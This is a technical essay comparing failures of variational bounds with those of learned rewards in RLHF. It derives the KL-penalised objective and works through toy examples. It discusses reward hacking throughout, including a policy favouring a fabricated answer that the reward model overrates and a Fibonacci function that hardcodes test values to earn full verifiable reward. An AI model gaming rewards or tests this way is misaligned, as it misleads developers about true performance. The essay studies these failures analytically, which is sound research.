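# Which failures of variational bounds carry over to learned rewards in AI alignment

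## Two stand-in objectives: variational bounds and learned rewards

Training a machine learning model means adjusting its parameters step by step to increase some number, but often nobody can compute the number that matters. Statisticians who fit models with hidden variables want a high likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to the observed data. For most such models they can't feasibly calculate it, so they optimise a variational bound, a computable quantity that always lies on one side of the likelihood. Developers of AI assistants want a language model whose answers people would endorse. No formula measures this, so they train the model against a learned reward, which is a score from another model fitted to human judgements. Much of the practical work in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, depends on such scores.

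Optimisers find degenerate solutions to both kinds of objective. These are parameter settings that raise the stand-in objective but leave performance on the real goal unchanged or worse. The failures of variational bounds are better understood because the mathematics is often exact. Both objectives also include a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. We can therefore ask which failures of variational bounds recur when we train language models against learned rewards, and whether the KL penalty offers the same protection and causes the same problems in both cases.

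### The evidence lower bound

A latent-variable model explains an observation x, such as a sentence, with an unobserved variable z, which might represent the sentence's topic. The model consists of a prior p(z) and a conditional distribution p(x|z). Their product is the joint probability p(x,z), and the likelihood p(x) is the sum of the joint over every value of z. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) explains that when a neural network computes p(x|z), this sum (or integral) has no exact solution and no efficient estimator. The posterior p(z|x), the distribution over z given x, can't be computed exactly or estimated efficiently either, because it equals p(x,z)/p(x).

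A variational autoencoder (VAE) gets round the obstacle with a second network, the inference network or encoder, which takes x and outputs an approximate posterior q(z|x). Because log p(x) does not depend on z, averaging it over q leaves it unchanged. Replace p(x) by p(x,z)/p(z|x), multiply and divide by q(z|x), split the logarithm, and the result is

log p(x) = average of log [p(x,z) / q(z|x)] + average of log [q(z|x) / p(z|x)],

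with both averages over z drawn from q. The first term is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, and everything in it is computable. The second is the KL divergence from the approximate to the true posterior. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the ELBO can never exceed log p(x). The shortfall, which goes by the name of bound gap or slack, equals that divergence exactly.

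In a small example, a latent variable has two states, A and B, and an observation x has joint probabilities p(x,A) = 0.24 and p(x,B) = 0.06. The likelihood is easy to compute here. It is 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30, and its natural logarithm is −1.204. The true posterior is 80/20 in favour of A. If the inference network outputs 50/50, the ELBO is 0.5 × log(0.24/0.5) + 0.5 × log(0.06/0.5) = −1.427, which is 0.223 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms) below the log-likelihood. The KL divergence from 50/50 to 80/20, computed separately, is also 0.223 nats.

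The same ELBO has another arrangement, which He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, use to explain what training rewards:

ELBO = average of log p(x|z) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The average measures how well the latent variable helps to reconstruct the data, and the KL term pulls q towards the prior. If A and B have prior probabilities of one half each, the 50/50 posterior has a reconstruction term of −1.427 and a KL of zero. The 80/20 posterior has a reconstruction term of −1.011 and a KL of 0.193, for a total of −1.204. This KL term measures distance from the prior, whereas the bound gap measures distance from the true posterior. Researchers often multiply the KL term by a penalty weight β. At β = 1 the expression is the ELBO, a larger β gives a looser lower bound, and with β below 1 the expression is no longer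 guaranteed to be a lower bound.

Burda and colleagues tightened the ELBO in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015). Their importance-weighted bound draws K samples of z from q, computes the weight p(x,z)/q(z|x) for each, and averages the weights inside the logarithm. The averaged weight is an unbiased estimate of p(x) for any K, but fluctuations in that estimate pull the bound below log p(x). *Importance Weighting and Variational Inference* (2018) explains that with more samples the average is near zero less often, which tightens the bound. In the two-state example, each weight is 0.48 or 0.12 with equal chance, and going from one sample to two raises the bound from −1.427 to −1.316, which halves its gap to log p(x).

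Posterior collapse is a degenerate solution in which the latent variables z carry no information about the data x. He et al. define it as a local optimum at which the approximate and true posteriors both equal the prior for every x. It is most common when p(x|z) is a strong autoregressive network, which predicts each word from the words before it and can therefore model text well without z. Measuring the bound gap cannot detect the collapse, because the gap is zero when the two posteriors are equal.

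### Rewards from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with a language model already trained on a large body of text and on demonstrations of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, which is easier than writing an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of such comparisons. Asked who the South African president was, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, but that label alone doesn't show whether the reason was the name, the caution or the greater length.

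A reward model condenses many such labels into a score r(x,y), where x now stands for the prompt and y for the answer. The usual recipe assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preference, in which the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

A lead of one point thus corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points to 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset. Only differences between scores matter, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. The reward model estimates the true reward, meaning the quantity that the designers want to raise, but nothing in the procedure keeps its score below or above the true reward. Its score is one kind of proxy reward, meaning any score that training optimises in place of the true reward. Reward hacking means raising the proxy in ways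 that do not raise the true reward, or that lower it.

In the last stage the language model, now under the name of policy and the symbol π, learns to produce answers that score well. The standard objective is

average of r(x,y) − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)),

where the average runs over prompts and over answers from the policy. The reference policy π_ref is usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Liu and colleagues give the reason for the KL penalty: without it, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model. Software estimates the divergence from the policy's own answers, by adding up over the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) the difference between the log-probabilities under the two models. The penalty is therefore heavy when the policy favours text that is improbable under the reference, while text that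 the policy has ceased to produce adds next to nothing. Practitioners speak of a KL budget, the amount of divergence in nats that a run spends or may spend.

The KL-penalised objective has the same form as reconstruction minus KL, with the reward replacing the reconstruction term and the reference policy replacing the prior. It is also a variational bound itself. Only experiments can show whether the penalty protects the true reward.

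### Ways of optimising, and other proxies

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) covers the main algorithms. The simplest is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but the selected answers follow a different distribution from the original one, and one can measure its KL divergence from the reference as for a trained policy.

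Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the model's parameters. For each token, it estimates an advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than a separate network, the value function, had predicted. Updates make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. PPO usually uses each batch of answers for up to four updates. Once a token's probability has moved in the intended direction by more than a fixed ratio since the batch began, that token receives no further gradient. This clipping limits how much the model changes on each batch, but PPO needs the KL penalty to limit the total change over many batches.

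DeepSeek's group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a value function. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and the others 0, each good answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each bad one about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, their rewards are equal and the prompt provides no learning signal.

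The reward can also come from a program. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a checker compares the final answer with a known solution or runs tests on the model's code. Lambert gives two examples. In one, the model must sum the primes below 20, and an extracted answer of 77 earns 1 while any other answer earns 0. In the other, it must write a Fibonacci function that returns the right values for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. These checks are much harder to exploit than a reward model, but they are still proxies. A function that returned 0, 1 and 55 for those three inputs and wrong values for all others would earn the full reward.

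For tasks without a checkable answer, developers may use a language model as judge. They give it the question, two candidate answers and written instructions, and ask for a verdict. The instructions that Lambert reproduces from MT-Bench, a test of chat models, tell the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. A policy might learn to exploit any of these features, at least if the judge does not follow its instructions perfectly.

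### Four questions

Four patterns from variational training are candidates for recurring with learned rewards.

1. Does the optimiser exploit slack? In the two-state example, suppose that the inference network cannot move from 50/50. Changing the model's joint probabilities from 0.24 and 0.06 to 0.145 each would raise the ELBO from −1.427 to −1.238. The log-likelihood would fall, from −1.204 to −1.238. The model has become worse and easier to approximate, and the bound counts that as progress. With rewards, the corresponding event is a rising proxy reward and a falling true reward.

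2. Does the outcome hinge on the penalty weight? A heavy KL term in a VAE favours latent variables that say nothing about the data. In RLHF a large β holds the policy near its starting point and a small one leaves it free to chase the score. Liu and colleagues warn that the tuning can materially change the final behaviour. If good results exist only in a narrow band of β, the penalty is a weak safeguard, because finding the band requires a measurement of the true reward.

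3. Does the optimiser exploit estimator bias? Training software estimates its objective from samples, and the estimate can be wrong on average. A constant error does no harm. An error that varies with the model's behaviour gives the optimiser something to enlarge. Lambert describes a possible case in GRPO, whose usual loss averages over the tokens of each answer, so that every token of a long answer receives a smaller gradient than a token of a short one. A wrong answer then meets less correction per token if it is long.

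4. Can a better bound, or a better reward model, give a worse training signal? For bounds the answer is yes. Rainforth, Kosiorek and colleagues (2018), in *Tighter Variational Bounds are Not Necessarily Better*, studied the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient, its average size divided by its standard deviation across samples. As K grows in the importance-weighted bound, this ratio falls like 1/√K for the inference network. With very many samples the estimate of the likelihood is accurate whatever q is, so the gradient that should improve q fades, and it fades faster than the noise. A reward model could conceivably rank answers more accurately and still give the policy less to learn from.

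### What the evidence can settle

A derivation holds for every model that meets its assumptions. For example, no experiment could overturn the proof that the gap between the bound and the log-likelihood equals a KL divergence. A proof can also show that some guarantee for bounds has no counterpart for rewards. Proofs are much less informative about where training ends up. A proof that a collapsed VAE is at a local optimum of the ELBO does not show how often ordinary training will end there.

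That requires experiments in which researchers know the correct answer. Rainforth and colleagues tested their theorem on a Gaussian model with 20 latent dimensions and 1,024 data points, which was small and regular enough for them to calculate the optimum exactly. Human approval has no formula, so experimenters studying rewards use a strong reward model or judge, called a gold reward, to stand in for the true reward. They train a proxy to imitate it and track both scores during optimisation. They can then establish whether a failure occurs in that setting, how soon, and what prevents it. How far the result extends to people depends on how closely the gold reward's scores match human judgements.

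Published training recipes and the behaviour of deployed models provide evidence about the case that matters most, full-scale systems with real users, but it is hard to isolate causes from them. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, removed the KL penalty as their runs grew longer and their rewards became less prone to over-optimisation. They evidently judged the penalty not worth keeping, but it is harder to tell whether removing it did any harm, because recipes differ in many respects at once and, as Lambert cautions, a team may have used a technique without mentioning it.

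## Derivation: the KL-penalised reward objective is itself a variational bound

A few lines of algebra turn the likeness between the RLHF objective and the ELBO into an identity. Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation, so that π(y) is the probability that the policy gives response y. The KL divergence from the reference is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log [π(y)/π_ref(y)]. The objective, J for short, is therefore

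J(π) = average of [r(y) − β log (π(y)/π_ref(y))].

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = β × average of log [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)].

The numerator is not a probability distribution, because its values do not sum to 1. Their sum is

Z = sum over all y of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β),

which is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference. Dividing by it gives a proper distribution,

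π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Now replace the numerator by Z × π*(y) and split the logarithm:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z depends on the reference, the reward and β, but not on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, so β log Z is an upper bound on J, and only π* reaches it. Dymetman (2026) proves the identity this way in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* and adds the corollary that, within any restricted set of policies, the one with the highest J has the smallest KL(π ‖ π*). This matters because real networks cannot represent every distribution. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the same π* by differentiating the objective, with a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1. Distributions of this form are called Gibbs distributions.

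In the correspondence with the ELBO, log Z plays the role of the log-likelihood, the policy is the approximate posterior, π* is the true posterior, and KL(π ‖ π*) is the bound gap. VAE training also changes the generative model, and therefore the log-likelihood. In RLHF with a frozen reference and a frozen reward model, log Z is constant, so every gain in J reduces the gap, as it would if we trained only a VAE's inference network and kept its generative model fixed.

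### The reference as prior, the reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, gave the identity its best-known interpretation. Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution and reweights it by how well each possibility accounts for some evidence. Here the prior is the reference policy. They introduce a yes-or-no variable O, called optimality, as the evidence and set the probability of a yes for response y to exp(r(y)). A probability cannot exceed 1, so rewards must be zero or negative. Any reward with an upper limit can be shifted down to meet this condition, and the shift does not change π*.

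Suppose that r(y) is the log-probability that y is inoffensive. Then p(O = 1) is the chance that a random response from the reference is inoffensive, and Bayes' rule gives

p(y | O = 1) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)) / Z,

which is π* at β = 1. For other values of β one divides the reward by β first. The RLHF objective is then exactly the ELBO on log p(O = 1), and training the policy is variational inference: it fits a tractable distribution to a posterior from which nobody can sample directly.

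The KL penalty therefore does more than keep the text fluent. At β = 0 the objective is the average reward alone, and the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or divides it in any way among several that tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from reward hacking and poor exploration. Even with a perfect reward and a complete search, the optimal model would, barring ties, give the same answer every time. They cite reports of lost fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

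They argue that a full distribution over translations has practical uses even when a user needs only the best one. Its probabilities indicate how uncertain the model is, and methods that compare many samples often give better results than taking the single most probable output.

### Exact inference, wrong posterior

The bound is tight when the policy equals π*, the posterior defined by the proxy reward. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses: an evasive one, a good one, and a fluent fabrication that the reward model badly overrates. The reference policy assigns them probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 5, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −2. With only three responses, π* can be calculated by hand.

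| β | Evasive | Good | Fabricated | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.668 | 0.314 | 0.018 | 0.40 | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.368 | 0.094 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.235 | 0.265 | 0.499 | 2.76 | −0.73 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | −2 |

At every positive β the policy equals π* and the bound gap is zero, which is a perfect result by the standards of variational inference. But the true reward peaks at 0.278, near β = 6.5, which is hardly better than no training. Below about β = 3.6 the exact optimum is worse than the reference, yet a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement as β decreased. The algebra is correct. With the true reward in place of the proxy, the optimum at β = 1 gives the good response 53% of the time and has a mean true reward of 0.53.

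A run can therefore go wrong through an inference error, where the policy fails to get close to π*, or a modelling error, where π* does not describe what people want. Korbak and colleagues count the separation of these two errors among the main benefits of the Bayesian view. The bound gap measures only the inference error.

The two can even offset each other. At β = 1 the ceiling β log Z is 1.09. Suppose that the optimiser never discovers the fabricated response and settles on the best mix of the other two, about 47% evasive and 53% good. Its J is only 0.40, so it has a gap of 0.69 nats, and as inference it has failed. Its true reward is 0.53, against −0.73 for the policy that closed the gap. A better optimiser would have done harm here. (Whether proxy errors tend to fall on the harmful side is a separate matter, since nothing in the identity fixes their sign.)

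The gap is also hard to measure outside toy problems, because Z is an average that rare responses can dominate. In the example at β = 1, half of Z comes from a response the reference produces once in a hundred samples.

### Why a small β concentrates the policy

In RLHF and RLVR, models often end up giving a few similar answers where many would be acceptable, a failure that goes by the name of mode collapse. The Bayesian account might suggest that the KL term prevents this. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the optimum itself is often collapsed, so that perfect training would produce the same result. Their main tool is the ratio of two responses under π*, in which Z cancels:

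log [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

In the optimal policy, differences in reward are divided by β and then exponentiated. If two responses are equally probable under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, reportedly a common value, the optimum favours the better one by a factor of e^100, which is more than 10^43. A reward model will rarely score two good essays within a thousandth of a point of each other, so the optimum will usually give one of them almost no probability.

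If the reference gives every response a nonzero probability, so does the optimum π*. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same π* and concludes from this property that the policy cannot collapse. That guarantee is too weak to be useful, because a response with a probability of 10^−43 satisfies it even though no user will ever see that response.

When the rewards are equal, as for correct answers in RLVR, the second term disappears and the ratio is the same as the reference's for any β, so lowering the penalty doesn't make an unusual correct answer more likely relative to a common one. When both rewards and reference probabilities differ, the preference flips at one value of β. In a simulation with two good regions, GX-Chen and colleagues predicted a flip at about β = 0.132 and observed it between 0.15 and 0.10. In the three-response example, the fabrication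 overtakes both other responses just below β = 1.2, which explains the abrupt change between the rows for β = 2 and β = 1.

The collapse in their language-model experiment is harder to attribute to the target. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one run collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which was more probable under the base model. But the optimum should preserve the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so runs that ended on 2 alone had not reached it, and at least some of the collapse was an inference error.

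Their remedy adds a bonus to the reward of every response above a quality threshold. The bonus offsets low probability under the reference and is just large enough to make all such responses equally probable in π*. With this change, many runs on the number task produced 1s and 2s in nearly equal shares. On open-ended questions, the method scored 1.45 to 1.60 on a reward model not used in training, compared with 1.28 to 1.32 for standard methods, with standard errors of about 0.1. However, the remedy still relies on the proxy reward to judge quality. With a threshold of 1 in the three-response example, it would make the fabrication as probable as the good response at every β, and the true reward at β = 8 would drop from 0.278 to −0.24.

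Other researchers blame the direction of the divergence. The reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π*), averages over the policy's own samples. Like the KL penalty itself, it therefore penalises the policy only weakly for leaving out regions where the target has substantial probability. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, trace the loss of diversity in reasoning models to this property, and *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also calls for alternatives to the reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues object that the direction matters only when the policy cannot match the target. If it can, the forward and reverse KL both reach their minimum of zero when the policy equals the target.

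Dymetman's analysis of binary rewards shows how the two explanations fit together. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, the ideal limit is benign because, as β goes to zero, π* approaches the reference restricted to its correct answers, with their relative probabilities intact. At exactly β = 0 this distribution has no advantage, since any mixture of correct answers earns the full reward, but a very small penalty is enough to favour a diverse mixture.

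A problem arises when the policy cannot represent that limit. For any two policies, the difference in J is the difference in the share of correct answers minus β times the difference in KL from the reference. When β is small, the difference in J depends almost entirely on the share of correct answers. A network can easily memorise one correct sequence but may be unable to reproduce the reference's distribution over all correct sequences.

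To test this, Dymetman built a problem small enough for exact calculation. There are 27 possible sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and the nine whose first and last tokens match count as correct. The policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so the last token cannot depend directly on the first. At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, whereas the restricted reference would have given about 49% to the other six correct sequences. At β = 0.1, the policy put 97% on just one of the three sequences that repeat a single token.

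The version of the same limited policy that minimised the forward KL stayed closer to the restricted reference, but it was correct only 39% of the time, barely above the reference's 35%. Anyone who needs one right answer would prefer the collapsed policy, though someone who samples many attempts at a hard problem or wants varied prose might not. Even when Dymetman gave the policy full capacity, training from the reference at a small β collapsed it, because the steep early gradient carried it to a single sequence. Starting instead from a solution found at a moderate β largely avoided this.

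### How far the Bayesian view justifies the penalty

Korbak and colleagues present their account as deriving the KL penalty from first principles, and the mathematics supports much of that claim. For each β there is a unique optimal policy, π*. Dymetman also shows that π* has the smallest KL divergence from the reference among all policies with the same mean proxy reward. How much reward a policy can achieve at a given divergence is a separate calculation.

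Korbak and colleagues also infer from practical results that RLHF succeeds more because it matches a distribution than because it maximises reward. Reward maximisation without a KL term degenerates, while Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a divergence from a target distribution and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to RLHF's.

*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) argues that the penalty also helps with safety, because developers will never be certain of having the right reward function, whereas ordinary human text carries a great deal of implicit information about what people value. Staying near that text could keep a model from acting in ways that people would find unthinkable. The penalty helps in this way in the three-response example at β = 8, where fabrication stays rare because the reference seldom produces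 it. But the protection is only as good as the reference. If the reference already fabricated a third of the time, the same penalty would penalise the model for moving away from that rate.

A reference can be a poor prior in other ways. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studied control policies with a reference fitted to expert behaviour. When its experiments shrank the reference's variance but kept its average action fixed, the KL term and the gradients exploded, and learning slowed or failed. A language model's reference is rarely so narrow over whole responses, but the result shows that a reference can capture typical behaviour accurately and still be a poor prior. *SAGE*, a training method for reasoning models, reshapes the reference according to the model's uncertainty. Its rationale is that a fixed reference favours dominant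 strategies, while removing the reference can let models exploit flaws in the reward.

The weakest part of the Bayesian account is the evidence. In ordinary inference, a likelihood is the probability of something that was observed, and its strength is not adjustable. The factor exp(r/β) is not the probability of an observation, and its strength depends on the choice of β, so Fan calls it a pseudo-likelihood. When the reward comes from a Bradley–Terry model, β = 1 does have a natural meaning. If people prefer one response to another 73% of the time and the reference gives both equally often, π* produces them in the ratio 73 to 27. At β = 0.001, the optimum is the one that would follow from counting the same evidence a thousand times, which few statisticians would call inference, even if it makes a better product.

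The effect of a given β also depends on the reference model. Dymetman calculates that, with a binary reward, an optimum with 90% correct answers requires β = 0.23 if the reference is right 10% of the time, and β = 0.45 if it is right half the time. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little guidance on choosing β. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the KL term only opposes that pressure and needs careful tuning.

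So the derivation justifies the form of the penalty for someone who already accepts the target. It gives no reason to accept the target or to think that a finished model is close to it. On the second point, Korbak's thesis distinguishes the fact that RLHF's optimum is a posterior from the stronger hypothesis that policies trained in practice behave like one. Fan likewise notes that PPO and GRPO optimise approximations to the objective and need not reach π*.

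The thesis also recommends treating alignment as a continual process, with each stage's posterior becoming the next stage's prior. This is sound when each stage brings new evidence. If a team resets the reference to the trained policy and keeps training with the same reward model, the exponential factors multiply and the same evidence counts twice. Two complete rounds at β = 2 have the same optimum as one round at β = 1. In the three-response example, the second round would lower the true reward from 0.18 to −0.73, with the penalty setting unchanged.

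## Derivation: a lower bound errs in one direction, a learned reward in both

The main difference between the two stand-in objectives fits in two lines:

ELBO = log-likelihood − gap, where the gap is never negative.

Proxy reward = true reward + error, where the error can have either sign.

Training raises the left-hand side of each line. In the first line, a larger gap lowers the score, so an optimiser can raise the score by shrinking the gap. In the second, a larger error raises the score, so an optimiser can raise it by finding responses that the reward model overrates. This applies even to accurate reward models, since they still have some errors.

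### What a rising score guarantees

An ELBO of −1.238 guarantees that the log-likelihood is at least −1.238, but not that training has improved it. In the two-state example from the first section, the ELBO rose by 0.189 to reach that value while the log-likelihood fell. The log-likelihood cannot drop below the new ELBO, so it can fall by at most the original gap between the two minus the rise in the ELBO. In the example, this limit is 0.223 − 0.189 = 0.034, which is exactly how much the log-likelihood fell. If the ELBO rises by more than the original gap, the log-likelihood must improve.

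A rising proxy reward sets no such limit. The change in true reward equals the change in proxy reward minus the change in error. Without a limit on the error, any rise in the proxy is compatible with any fall in the true reward. If we knew that the error always lay between −c and +c, a rise of more than 2c would prove an improvement. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note in *Correlated Proxies* that some earlier work assumes the error is limited in this way, but they find that in many realistic cases the two rewards can differ by arbitrarily large amounts in certain situations.

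The KL-penalised objective is also a lower bound, but on the wrong quantity, β log Z, which depends on the proxy rewards, including their errors.

The ELBO's guarantee covers only the exact ELBO on the data used to compute it. Software works with noisy estimates, and a model that fits its training data well can fit new data badly. The guarantee is also useful only when the bound is maximised, since a procedure that minimises a lower bound can do so just by widening the gap between the bound and the quantity it bounds (a later section covers this case).

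### The optimiser's curse

A reward model can overestimate the output it ranks highest even if its errors average zero. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers an analyst who estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, because choosing the highest estimate selects for overestimation as well as for value.

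In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the analyst who picks that option should expect its true value to fall 0.85 short of the estimate, even though no other option is better. This expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, but more slowly than the original article reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) puts it at 0.54 rather than 0.22 when the separation is 1, where the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time.

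Suppose a reward model scores 100 candidate answers whose true values are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Each proxy score is the true value plus an independent error from the same distribution, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.414. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest proxy score averages 2.51 × 1.414 = 3.55. True value and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average each accounts for half of the highest score, and the winning answer's true value averages about 1.77.

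The selection was still worthwhile, since a random candidate is worth 0 on average, though a perfect judge would have found one worth 2.51. If the reward model were less accurate, with errors that had a standard deviation of 3, the winning score would rise to an average of 7.9 and the winner's true value would fall to an average of 0.79.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for how much the winner's score overstates its true value, which is (1 − h²) × σ × κ. Here h² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and κ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, where n is the number of candidates. In the example, the overstatement is 0.5 × 1.414 × 2.51 = 1.77. κ rises slowly with n, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which studies cautious forms of best-of-n sampling,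 cites its classical limit of √(2 log n). Raising n from 100 to 10,000 increases the average winning score only from 3.55 to 5.45.

With independent normal errors of equal size, searching harder still raises the expected true value, so the winner's curse causes disappointment rather than harm. This can change when most candidates are harmful. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives the example of a proposed change with a true effect of −1, measured with an error whose standard deviation is 1. A rule that accepts any change with a positive measured effect accepts this one 16% of the time. When it does, the measured effect averages +0.53, while the true effect is still −1.

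A fresh evaluation can reveal the overstatement. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) withholds the test outcomes from the optimiser, which removes the curse from the evaluation. Similarly, a second reward model with independent errors would give the winner in the 100-candidate example an average score of 1.77. But two reward models trained on similar comparisons may share errors, such as overrating long answers.

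*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which splitting the sample doesn't help. The predictive model is accurate, stable and calibrated, and the historical data come from random assignment. Yet the whole predicted outcome is illusory, because the optimiser picks a treatment from a region where data are sparse. In their survey, Liu, Shi and Sun make the corresponding point that what matters in RLHF is the error on the responses that optimisation selects, which may be rare or absent in the preference data.

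### Subtracting the uncertainty

One remedy for errors of both signs is to lower the scores until they err on one side. In the 100-candidate example, halving every score removes the average error, even for the winner, but the true value still falls below the halved score half the time. Given the score, the true value has a standard deviation of 0.71, so for a typical winner, whose halved score is 1.77, a floor with 95% confidence is 1.77 − 1.64 × 0.71 = 0.61. This calculation assumes that we know the distributions of the true values and the errors.

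Developers can train several reward models and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that their scores for a single answer about who created Superman varied widely. A lower confidence bound is the average score minus a multiple of the spread.

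Their theorem assumes that each score equals the true reward plus an independent normal error with mean zero and known variance. The bound then holds for all policies at once, with probability 1 − δ, if the multiple is √(N ln(1/δ)), where N is the number of prompt–response pairs. (This follows from their proof. The printed theorem has the ratio inside the exponential upside down.)

The bound is very loose. With one prompt, 1,000 possible responses and 95% confidence, the multiple is about 55. If all the errors have the same standard deviation, a policy that moves from a uniform reference to a single response loses about 55 standard deviations of score. The largest of 1,000 independent normal errors averages only 3.2 standard deviations, and a multiple of 3.9 would cover all of them with 95% confidence. The space of possible texts is far larger than 1,000, so the theorem's multiple is useless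 for a language model.

Banerjee and colleagues therefore trained with a milder objective, in which the KL penalty on each response is proportional to the variance of its score. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, 80 times with this penalty and 80 times with an ordinary one, and used a larger reward model as the gold reward. With the ordinary penalty, 29% of runs ended no better than the reference, compared with 5% with the new one. The new penalty caused no detectable drop in the average gold reward, which was 0.34 with it and 0.31 without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

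Six more comparisons, with two other language models, also showed lower risk and no detectable change in the average. But in these comparisons the researchers drew the training reward at random from an interval and defined the true reward as the interval's midpoint, which made the errors unbiased by construction.

Errors that all the reward models share are harder to deal with. In the three-response example of the previous section, the fabricated answer had a proxy reward of 5 and a true reward of −2. Suppose ten reward models all overrate it, with a mean score of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. We would have to subtract 14 standard deviations to reach its true value, and 8 just to bring it level with the good answer. Disagreement among the models doesn't reveal a misconception they all share, because it measures only what varies between training runs.

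A single reward model can also predict both a mean and a standard deviation for each response. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that comparisons alone cannot determine the two. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so the absolute width of the interval is arbitrary. Doubling the scores doesn't change which answer best-of-n sampling selects, but in KL-penalised training it is equivalent to halving β.

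Their remedy is to add labels that record whether each response exceeds two fixed quality thresholds. With a reward model trained this way, choosing responses by a lower quantile of the predicted distribution gave better gold scores in best-of-n sampling. However, the standard deviation here represents disagreement among annotators, and the reward model can be badly wrong about a response on which annotators agree.

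### Training a reward model to be pessimistic

Another approach makes the reward model itself pessimistic. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tune an ordinary reward model so that it still explains the human comparisons but gives the answers that best-of-n sampling selects with it the lowest possible scores relative to those of a reference policy. The procedure thus looks, among reward models that fit the data about equally well, for one that gives low relative scores to the answers selected with it. The reference policy is needed because preferences determine only differences in reward, so a lower bound can apply only to those differences.

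The intended result is a tight lower bound on true performance. The theorem instead guarantees that, under standard assumptions, best-of-n sampling with the pessimistic model performs comparably to best-of-n sampling with any other reward model, provided that the preference data cover the answers the other model would select. It doesn't guarantee that a particular score lies below the true reward, or that good answers of a kind missing from the data will get a fair score.

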